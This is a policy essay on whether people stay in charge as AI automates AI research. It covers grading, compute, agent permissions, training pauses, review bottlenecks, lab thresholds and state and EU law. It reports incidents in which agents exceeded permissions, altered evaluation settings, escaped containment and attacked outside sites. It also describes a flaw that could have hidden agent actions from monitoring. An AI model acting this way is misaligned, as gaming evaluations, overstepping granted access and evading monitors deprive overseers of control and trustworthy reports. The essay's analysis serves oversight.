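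If one comparison in twenty is like this and the model ranks a million pairs, it makes 50,000 small choices. Staff who check a random thousand pairs will see about 50 of them. If they notice that the model favours gentle answers and rewrite the document to stop it, they are still in charge of the goal. But a preference that affects only one comparison in 100,000 would appear about ten times in the million, and a sample of a thousand would have about a 1% chance of including even one case.

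A lab could find out how much its grader influences the goal by training the same model several times with the same document but different graders. If the results vary more than they do across repeated runs with one grader, the graders determine part of the goal. Otherwise, the document determines most of it.

A model can score well in training without learning the goal its developers intended. Pachocki says that rewarding a model for following a spec or constitution usually works well but can be brittle, because the model has to generalise from its training to new situations. He says that during the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but broke other rules implied by the spirit of their training. He describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company.

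According to The Decoder, Pachocki and Altman expect that choosing which goals are worth pursuing will remain one of people's main jobs in the long run. Someone who decides that the next model should be more honest has done that job, but the model's honesty will also depend on data and grades that she may never see.

### Compute

People have firmer control over compute. Agents can't sign contracts for data centres, and software can enforce a budget. Within that budget, though, agents allocate some of the compute themselves. When OpenAI counts how many agents a researcher runs at once, it includes agents that her agents started, so she may have approved only the first one. The company can see how much she spends, but it can't tell from that whether the experiments were worth running.

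OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease, which would give the people who allocate it more influence over research. The company's records from August show them using that influence. On August 7, OpenAI confined GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments because preliminary evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. Compute for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Total compute in that work therefore fell only slightly, which matters to anyone hoping to slow AI by restricting compute.

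Those percentages are consistent only if the other models were already using about three times as much compute as the Astra-class ones and total compute fell by only about 2%. So OpenAI enforced a limit on one class of models without using noticeably less compute. People chose to move the work, so human control didn't fail. But when people restrict one model, its chips will go to another unless somebody also decides to leave them idle, which is expensive.

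Monitoring agents also takes compute. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute (the compute used to run models) that it covers. At that rate, a lab with a fixed amount of compute can do about a sixth less of the monitored work, so it has to give up some research to monitor its agents.

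### Tools

Labs also decide what agents may do, for example whether they can run code, search the web or use a colleague's password. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents exceeded their permissions and changed evaluation settings on the company's systems.

Permissions set out what an agent may do, but the incidents show that what it can do depends on the safeguards around it and on whether anyone notices when it breaks the rules. OpenAI could have taken the agents' tools away at any time, but its staff didn't notice the misconduct for weeks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a slightly different account, in which one team had seen warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise what those signs meant. OpenAI says it has since made clearer rules about when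 staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

The incidents are much weaker evidence that agents have research aims of their own. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which OpenAI asked to help investigate, described the agents' behaviour as score-seeking and not as part of a longer-term scheme. OpenAI's agents broke rules to pursue a score on a test that people had set.

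An incident involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is similar in this respect. The model took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic said it at first believed it was in a simulation, and kept believing this after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet. It was also willing to do harm to finish its task. Those are serious faults, but they don't amount to choosing a different task.

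Agents could still move research in a direction that neither they nor the people in charge chose. If an agent alters an evaluation and a model's score goes up, staff who trust the score may keep a training method that doesn't work.

Labs have responded by giving agents less access. Nolan reports that Anthropic cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April. OpenAI tightened its restrictions again after another research model gained limited internet access in September. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

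This is a sensible use of agents because they can try far more ways out than a human team could. But it means people rely partly on AI to learn how well they have contained it. An agent that found a way out and didn't report it would leave them too confident. Outside checks help with that. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every one that affected its production safeguards, though BNN Bloomberg notes that the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

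### Stopping

People did stop AI work several times in 2026:

| When | What stopped | Who decided | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Access to two Anthropic models | US Commerce Department | The models returned on July 1 |
| Summer | Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning | OpenAI | Work resumed in stages after two weeks, but the largest planned run stayed on hold |
| Summer | Training of some unreleased Anthropic models | Anthropic | The pause lasted several weeks |
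| September | Training of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | Training resumed on October 1 |
| September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra |

The government made only one of these decisions. According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The order shows that people outside a lab can overrule it, at least on who gets access to a finished model. It is weaker evidence that they could stop a training run, because they might not know about it.

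OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the clearest case of people deciding. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. It had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. OpenAI had the authority and some relevant evidence, and a decision not to release something is easy to enforce. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for this but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide.

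However, a lab can withhold a model from customers and go on using it for research. Stopping internal use does more to keep people in charge of AI development, and OpenAI has done that too. During a limited internal trial of a model built to work by itself for very long periods, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed. It paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring.

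On September 20, OpenAI had the authority and information to stop a model's run but was slow to do so. When a research model got around its limits, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown then failed, and nobody stopped the run by hand until two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The September run continued for five times that long. OpenAI later abandoned the run and planned to retrain the model from scratch.

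OpenAI wants to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems. Anthropic has built a system that blocks an agent's action if it looks like an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. People can stay in charge even when the decision to stop is automated. A homeowner, for example, keeps control of her electricity when a circuit breaker trips, because she or her electrician chose the breaker and she decides when to switch the power back on.

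The comparison to a circuit breaker works if people set the limit and control the restart. It works less well if the breaker is an AI model that judges whether another model is misbehaving, because the first model also decides thousands of times a day to let the second continue. People would have to check a sample of those decisions to know whether they still agreed with them.

### Pressures against stopping

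Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again. But the training pauses of 2026 were short and came after something had gone wrong. A longer stop would set a lab back much more, because its competitors would keep going.

Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, and each could verify that the others had. An invented example shows why verification matters. Suppose two labs each value a joint pause at 3 and a continued race at 1. A lab that pauses alone gets 0, while its rival takes the lead and gets 4. Each lab then does better by continuing whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses and 1 instead of 0 if the rival continues. So both continue and get 1, although both would prefer a joint pause.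 If each can check on the other, neither can continue in secret while the other pauses. The choice is then between a joint pause and a race, and both choose the pause.

This is a good reason to want verification, but it also means Anthropic's statement doesn't commit the company to stop today. Anthropic admits training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. It also says a lab could pause alone immediately, but that this would accomplish much less and mostly change who is in front. In February 2026, the company dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop alone while competitors pressed ahead, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. Yet Anthropic did pause some training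 alone that summer, before any verification existed. Competition may therefore be a bigger obstacle to long pauses than to short ones.

Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors usually want growth. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained that technology companies have often said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China.

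The strongest reason Pachocki sees for training much smarter models quickly is to defend against other dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular, since the answer to powerful AI becomes more powerful AI. The argument could still be right, because a lab that stopped might leave hospitals and power grids open to attack by somebody else's agents. But it will apply at least as strongly to each later generation of models, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. Pachocki seems to recognise this difficulty, since he also writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

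### Why human review becomes the bottleneck

Pressure to go faster affects everyday checks as well as pauses. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, with each step done after the last, and people spend 10 of those hours on review. If AI makes the other 90 hours of work instantaneous, the project still takes 10 hours, which is ten times as fast as before. Any further speedup would have to come from spending less time on review.

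This is Amdahl's law. If people keep a fraction *h* of the work and AI does the rest *s* times as fast, then

speedup = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

With *h* at 0.1, the speedup gets closer and closer to 10 as *s* grows. The time that review takes up, and the reward for cutting it, grow as well:

| Speed of AI's part | Hours for the project | Speedup | Share of time spent on review | Increase in pace if the lab halves review |
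|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 | 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 10 times | 19 | 5.3 | 53% | 36% |
| 100 times | 10.9 | 9.2 | 92% | 85% |
| Instant | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

Before AI, halving review time would have sped up projects by about 5%, which was hardly worth the risk. Once every other step is instant, the same cut doubles the lab's pace, because review is the only step anyone waits for. Reviewers are as useful as before, and they are the only people left in the process who can catch a mistake or refuse a change. The lab therefore has the most reason to shorten the step through which people still control the work.

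The example understates the reviewers' workload because it assumes that the amount of review needed stays the same. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who used to review code for an hour a day would now need eight hours to give every line the same attention. The lab can get more projects through by hiring more reviewers to work in parallel, but each project still has to wait for its own review. Otherwise, the lab has to review less carefully or let AI do more of the reviewing.

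Anthropic has chosen to let AI do more. In the retrospective test, its automated Claude reviewer caught bugs that had got past the existing checks, which is good evidence that Claude adds something to human review. It isn't evidence that Claude could replace human review, because the test left out the bugs that people had caught, and Claude might have missed some of those.

Pachocki wants people to remain part of the improvement process, and labs don't speak of wanting to remove them. He expects progress to depend more and more on how confident a lab can be in its monitoring. But Anthropic suggests that finding and fixing bottlenecks may become an organisation's most important skill, and it names human code review as one of its own bottlenecks. A lab can fix that bottleneck by improving its checks or by settling for weaker ones, and outsiders who saw only its speed couldn't tell which it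 had done.

An engineer who is approving changes she hasn't had time to understand would do more good by testing the grading signal that agents work against. An hour of that testing affects every experiment they run against the signal, rather than just the code she would have read. But people who read code also find problems nobody thought to test for, and a lab that stopped reading it entirely would need another way to find them.

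## How the definition decides which safety rules apply

An outsider has to see a lab's records to learn whether it has improved its checks or settled for weaker ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, requires an outside review only if Anthropic's models have crossed a threshold for automating AI research and the public version of its risk report omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. Whether a review is required therefore depends heavily on what counts as crossing the threshold, and Anthropic has reworded that definition twice since February 2026.

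### Anthropic's two tests

Under the version that took effect on July 8, Anthropic's models cross the threshold if they pass either of two tests. They pass the substitution test if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times the cost. They pass the acceleration test if progress in their overall capabilities has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, and the doubling is plausibly "substantially attributable" to automated research or engineering. The acceleration test also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

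Anthropic writes that it wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". Elsewhere it reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that builds its successor fully autonomously, but a lab could pass the threshold's acceleration test while people still choose every project. The looser standard makes sense for a safety rule, because a warning should come before the event. But it also means Anthropic can truthfully say that nobody has reached recursive self-improvement while its rule about it already applies.

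Whether progress has "doubled" also depends on the earlier rate it is compared with. Anthropic has to compare the present rate with its fastest extended period of progress before AI contributed much, over at least three generations of models. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration uses the average rate between March 2024 and October 2025, about 15 points a year on Anthropic's capability index, against 29 points now. If the fastest earlier rate were, say, 18 points a year, 29 points would be a 1.6-fold acceleration, and Anthropic would have to reach 36 to double its pace. Markus Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a slow stretch before late 2025 may make the later rise look bigger than it is.

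The July revision also settled how to treat cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing down. Suppose a shortage of chips would have halved a lab's pace, and AI doubles it back to where it was. Half of the lab's progress now depends on AI, but this doesn't count toward the acceleration test, however large AI's share becomes. Anthropic argues that if other factors keep cancelling out AI's help, progress might continue at the same rate indefinitely. That's a fair argument about runaway progress, but a lab could come to depend on AI for nearly everything before it met the substitution test.

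### What happens after a crossing

Anthropic used to promise that it would stop training unless it could be certain of safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes crossing a threshold under that promise as a binary trigger. Anthropic has since dropped the promise, and crossing the automated-research threshold no longer automatically stops training. Its plan for that point includes ambitious security research, regular alignment assessments, and an "eyes on everything" state in which it logs all critical AI development work and uses AI to search the logs for problems.

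The policy includes two promises to delay, and both depend on competitors. If Anthropic has crossed the threshold or is about to, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon do the same, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all its rivals at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs. If one careless rival is close behind, neither promise applies. Anthropic could therefore have to delay in one year but not in another, even with the same model.

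Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. A developer past the threshold should be able to show that even its own chief executive couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also be suspicious of its own safety evidence, because AI may have done much of the analysis and could have manipulated it. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting these standards alone.

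### From "not yet" to "imminently"

In February, Anthropic concluded that its models were below the threshold. Most of its autonomy tests had saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

The next risk report came out on August 14 and covered Anthropic's models as of July 15. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's clearest evaluations no longer registered gains in capability. Anthropic said publicly that the speedup from AI had "not yet" reached a factor of two. It also described an unreleased "Model 2", which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. The company planned to keep Model 2 for internal use but was not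 slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes the August figure as a comparison with how fast the research would go without AI. The acceleration test also includes a comparison with the past pace of progress, which can give a different answer. If AI makes progress 2.2 times as fast as it would be without AI, but that pace without AI has fallen to 85% of its old level because good ideas are harder to find, progress is only 1.87 times as fast as before.

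METR published its review of the August report on November 5. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed what it calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold". These judgements are compatible because an early warning is meant to come before the risk is high. The review came out almost twelve weeks after the report. Under the compulsory procedure, Anthropic would have asked reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the report.

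Anthropic had meanwhile filed to sell shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its technology. According to Cotra, it stated in the prospectus in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The wording matters legally because American courts have let investors sue companies that presented a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened. "May" is therefore legally safe only if Anthropic had not already met the threshold.

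Cotra compared METR's findings with the policy and concluded on November 6 that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. METR's findings about the pace of progress and AI's part in it roughly match the two main conditions, though Cotra had not seen the redacted evidence behind those findings.

Anthropic applies the test to itself, with its responsible scaling officer deciding how to interpret the policy. The officer and the chief executive approve each risk report. Brinsa reports that the officer, Sam McCandlish, wrote after METR's assessment that AI was speeding up research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". The company also has reasons to want the acceleration that the test is supposed to detect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic will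 lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it.

Mowshowitz predicted in his review of the August report that if a lab's model crossed a threshold without seeming to do any harm, the lab would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects labs to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it has technically crossed no threshold. He thinks they should honour thresholds even when a crossing seems harmless, since a commitment is worth little if a company drops it once it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's July revision could fit his prediction, or it could be, as the company says, a correction to a definition that has "proven difficult to operationalize".

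### A causal dispute becomes a compliance question

The attribution clause excludes a doubling that comes from more staff, more compute or general productivity. Whether the rule applies therefore depends on what caused Anthropic's acceleration, which METR and Karthik Tadepalli disagree about. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, while Tadepalli attributes 44% to it.

Both figures probably satisfy the clause as written, because 44% is a substantial part. Under a stricter clause, AI's share of the gain would have to double the lab's pace by itself. At METR's 80%, the lab's total pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old one, because 80% of a gain of 1.25 is 1. At Tadepalli's 44%, it would have to reach about 3.3 times. The same lab, working at 2.5 times its old pace, would therefore meet the stricter clause by METR's accounting but fall well short by Tadepalli's.

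The policy leaves open how to count compute that a lab buys because of AI. The clause distinguishes "increased compute" from automation, but this compute is also a result of automation. A lab that wanted to stay below the threshold could count it only as increased compute. The clause also distinguishes hiring from automation, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup.

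Under the current wording, though, automation only has to be a *plausible* explanation of the doubling, so doubt about the cause makes it easier to conclude that the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's own staff disagree about how much of the speedup comes from AI, so it would be hard to call METR's estimate implausible. The company has better grounds for saying "not yet" if it questions the choice of baseline or the measurement of the doubling, since METR's alternative methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's own published estimate in late September was a speedup of at least 1.5 times, which leaves open whether it had reached 2.

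### OpenAI and Google DeepMind draw the line elsewhere

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical level is recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. A model can reach it either by being a superhuman research scientist or by causing a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

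The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also separates speed from automation. A model reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to develop AI and progress has become substantially faster than it was historically. It reaches the automation level when it could do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a comparable cost.

| Company | Test of what AI could replace | Test of speed | Must AI be the cause? |
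|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | All its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Twice the earlier rate | Plausibly, in substantial part |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A superhuman research scientist | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Any team working on AI, at a similar cost | "Substantially" faster | Yes |

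A lab whose models are improving twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, would meet Anthropic's speed threshold. It would arguably meet Google DeepMind's, though the company could dispute what "substantially" means. It would fall far short of OpenAI's threshold, which is a fivefold speedup. OpenAI said it would halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, whereas Anthropic's threshold triggers reviews and plans. It makes some sense for a later threshold to trigger a more drastic response. But because the thresholds differ so much, two labs that both report being "below the threshold" may be in very different positions.

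### Telling routine development from the recursive kind

In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, who directs AI security research at the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which "configurations" call for stronger safeguards. She treats this partly as a question about how a lab uses its models.

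The word "configurations" is helpful because a model can be routine in one arrangement and recursive in another. Suppose a lab uses the same model in two ways. In the first, it fixes bugs in training code, and a person merges each fix. In the second, it proposes training recipes, tests them on small models, and passes the best ones to a training run that produces its replacement. A threshold based on the model's abilities would treat both uses the same, whereas one based on the arrangement would apply to the second even if the lab used a slightly weaker model there.

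Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to cover any internal model that it is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", even if it never releases the model. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research than the models it has already analysed.

Describing an arrangement requires measuring it, and in March 2026 Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside groups. Some track how far automation has gone, including the number of researchers, how a lab divides its compute, and what share of research spending goes to capital such as chips instead of staff. Others concern control: how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, what permissions agents have, and how often agents subvert the rules.

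Chan and colleagues care most about the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight a lab needs and the oversight it achieves. They distinguish what a lab achieves from what it could achieve. For example, a lab's agents might make 1,000 changes a week that need a person's attention. Its staff have time to examine 800 but examine only 500, because they spend the rest of their time on new projects. The gap is 500. The lab would need to hire people to close 200 of it, but could close the other 300 right away by changing what its current staff work on.

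Automation could widen or narrow the gap in oversight. Agents leave detailed logs that make their work easier to audit than a person's, and a lab can monitor them continuously, which employees wouldn't tolerate. But agents also produce more work to check, and researchers who no longer write code may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

No metric is reliable alone. The capital share rises when a lab replaces engineers with agents, but also when chips get more expensive. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. They would worry, for example, if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while reviews found more defects in its work.

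Several of the figures would have helped in Anthropic's case. For example, regular data on how the company divided its compute would help settle the argument between METR and Tadepalli. Such data are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of them confidentially and perhaps publish industry totals. Totals would help little in judging whether one lab had crossed its own threshold, but a government could use them to see whether the whole field was speeding up.

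### What the law requires for models inside a lab

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers' internal use of their models but doesn't define self-improvement. A large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from its own use of its frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage in one of several ways the law lists, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

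These duties don't depend on how fast research moves or who directs it. If agents made a lab's research ten times as fast and the lab judged that no catastrophe was foreseeable, it could comply by reporting that judgement. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, so the public might not learn of the speedup. Anthropic notes that its own policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense rather than as SB 53 defines it, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk under one definition but not the other.

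New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The version the legislature passed in June 2025 counted using a model as deploying it, except when it was used to train or develop a frontier model. That exception would have left much of the work in this debate outside the deployment rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law.

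Whether the EU AI Act applies depends mostly on whether a company has put a model on the market. The act exempts research, testing and development before that point, as well as models that a company builds solely for scientific research and development. A recital, which guides how courts read the act, adds that a model doesn't count as on the market if its developer uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

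It's unclear how this applies to a model like Anthropic's Model 2. If Anthropic uses it to build the next Claude, that use could count as an internal process, or as essential to a product, because customers will pay for the result. The second reading gets stronger as AI comes closer to building its successor.

The exemption for testing before release is now in dispute because of the attacks by escaped agents. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) says the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers consider such testing exempt. The Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of Bloomberg's reporting. The Commission could point out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.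 OpenAI could reply that it had set up a closed test and that its agents left it. It would be strange if a lab gained legal protection because its containment had failed, but the wording allows that argument.

### What a limit would limit

A rule that goes beyond reporting has to restrict something, and there are at least three candidates.

A government could limit AI's use in research. Chan and colleagues mention requiring a minimum level of human involvement. Such a rule would address who directs the work, but a lab could satisfy it by having an engineer approve each plan after reading it for a minute. Inspectors would have to check whether the engineer had alternatives and enough time to compare them.

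A limit on R&D compute would be easier to measure, since chips draw electricity and run software that keeps records. It would apply however the work was divided between people and AI, so nobody would have to settle what caused the acceleration. But a lab that keeps improving its algorithms gets more from each chip, so the same cap would allow more progress every year. Many data centres also serve customers, and a lab could be tempted to record an experiment as work for customers.

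OpenAI's leaders would rather limit **capability itself**. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The limits would rise over time, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Their suggested yardstick, which comes from Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

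perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next (strictly, the next word or piece of a word), and N is the number of words. If it gave four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

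Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thinks a perplexity limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at programming without improving its predictions of text. A lab that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models through reinforcement learning.

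Kaplan's objections are to the measure used, and combining several tests might answer some of them. A capability limit is attractive mainly because it applies to a dangerous model whether AI, people or a new data centre produced it. For the same reason, it gives no warning that a lab has started to speed up.

### One lab and four triggers

Suppose a lab's best model scores 100 on a capability index, and the lab's top score used to rise by 15 points a year. At the start of year 1, AI writes 90% of the lab's code, but models improve only 1.2 times as fast as before, and the top score reaches 118 by the end of the year. In year 2, models improve twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI, though people still choose every project. The score reaches 148. In year 3, models improve four times as fast as before, and staff approve most of the agents' plans after a short look. The score reaches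 208. At the start of year 4, AI begins to build its successors without any human involvement.

Four regulators watch this lab, and each acts on a different trigger. The one that tracks the pace of progress needs six months of data to be sure the pace has doubled.

| Trigger | When it fires | Score at that point | Progress since the start, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes more than half the code | Before year 1 | Below 100 | 0 |
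| Progress is twice as fast | Middle of year 2 | 133 | 2.2 |
| The model scores 150 | Start of year 3 | 150 | 3.3 |
| AI builds its successor alone | Start of year 4 | 208 | 7.2 |

The code trigger fires too often. It would have fired at Anthropic long ago, and it would fire at a lab where agents write huge amounts of code that hardly matters. An autonomy trigger based on Anthropic's strict definition fires too late, after the lab has made more than seven years' worth of progress in three years. The lab could also postpone it indefinitely by keeping one employee to approve each successor, even if she didn't understand what she was approving.

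Suppose models become seriously dangerous at a score of 180. The acceleration trigger then gives a little over a year's warning. The capability trigger gives about six months, although the same 30-point rise would have taken two years at the old pace. A capability limit gives less warning at a faster lab, so whoever sets it needs to know how fast the lab is moving.

The acceleration trigger also has weaknesses. If the lab had doubled its pace in year 2 by buying chips, the trigger would have fired even though AI had done nothing new. An attribution clause, which counts only acceleration caused by AI, would prevent that false alarm, but the lab could then dispute the cause while its models improved. If the dispute lasted another six months, the trigger would fire no earlier than the capability limit. If a chip shortage had held the overall pace steady, the trigger would never have fired.

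The regulators would do better to use several triggers, each with a heavier duty than the last. When AI writes most of the code, the lab could start reporting how it divides its compute and who approves its projects, which is a small burden even if the alarm is false. If the pace of progress doubled, regulators could bring in an outside reviewer without waiting for agreement about the cause. At 150, the lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before it trained anything stronger. A rule that applied only at full autonomy would then add little, because the lab would already need permission for the 58 points of progress leading up to it.
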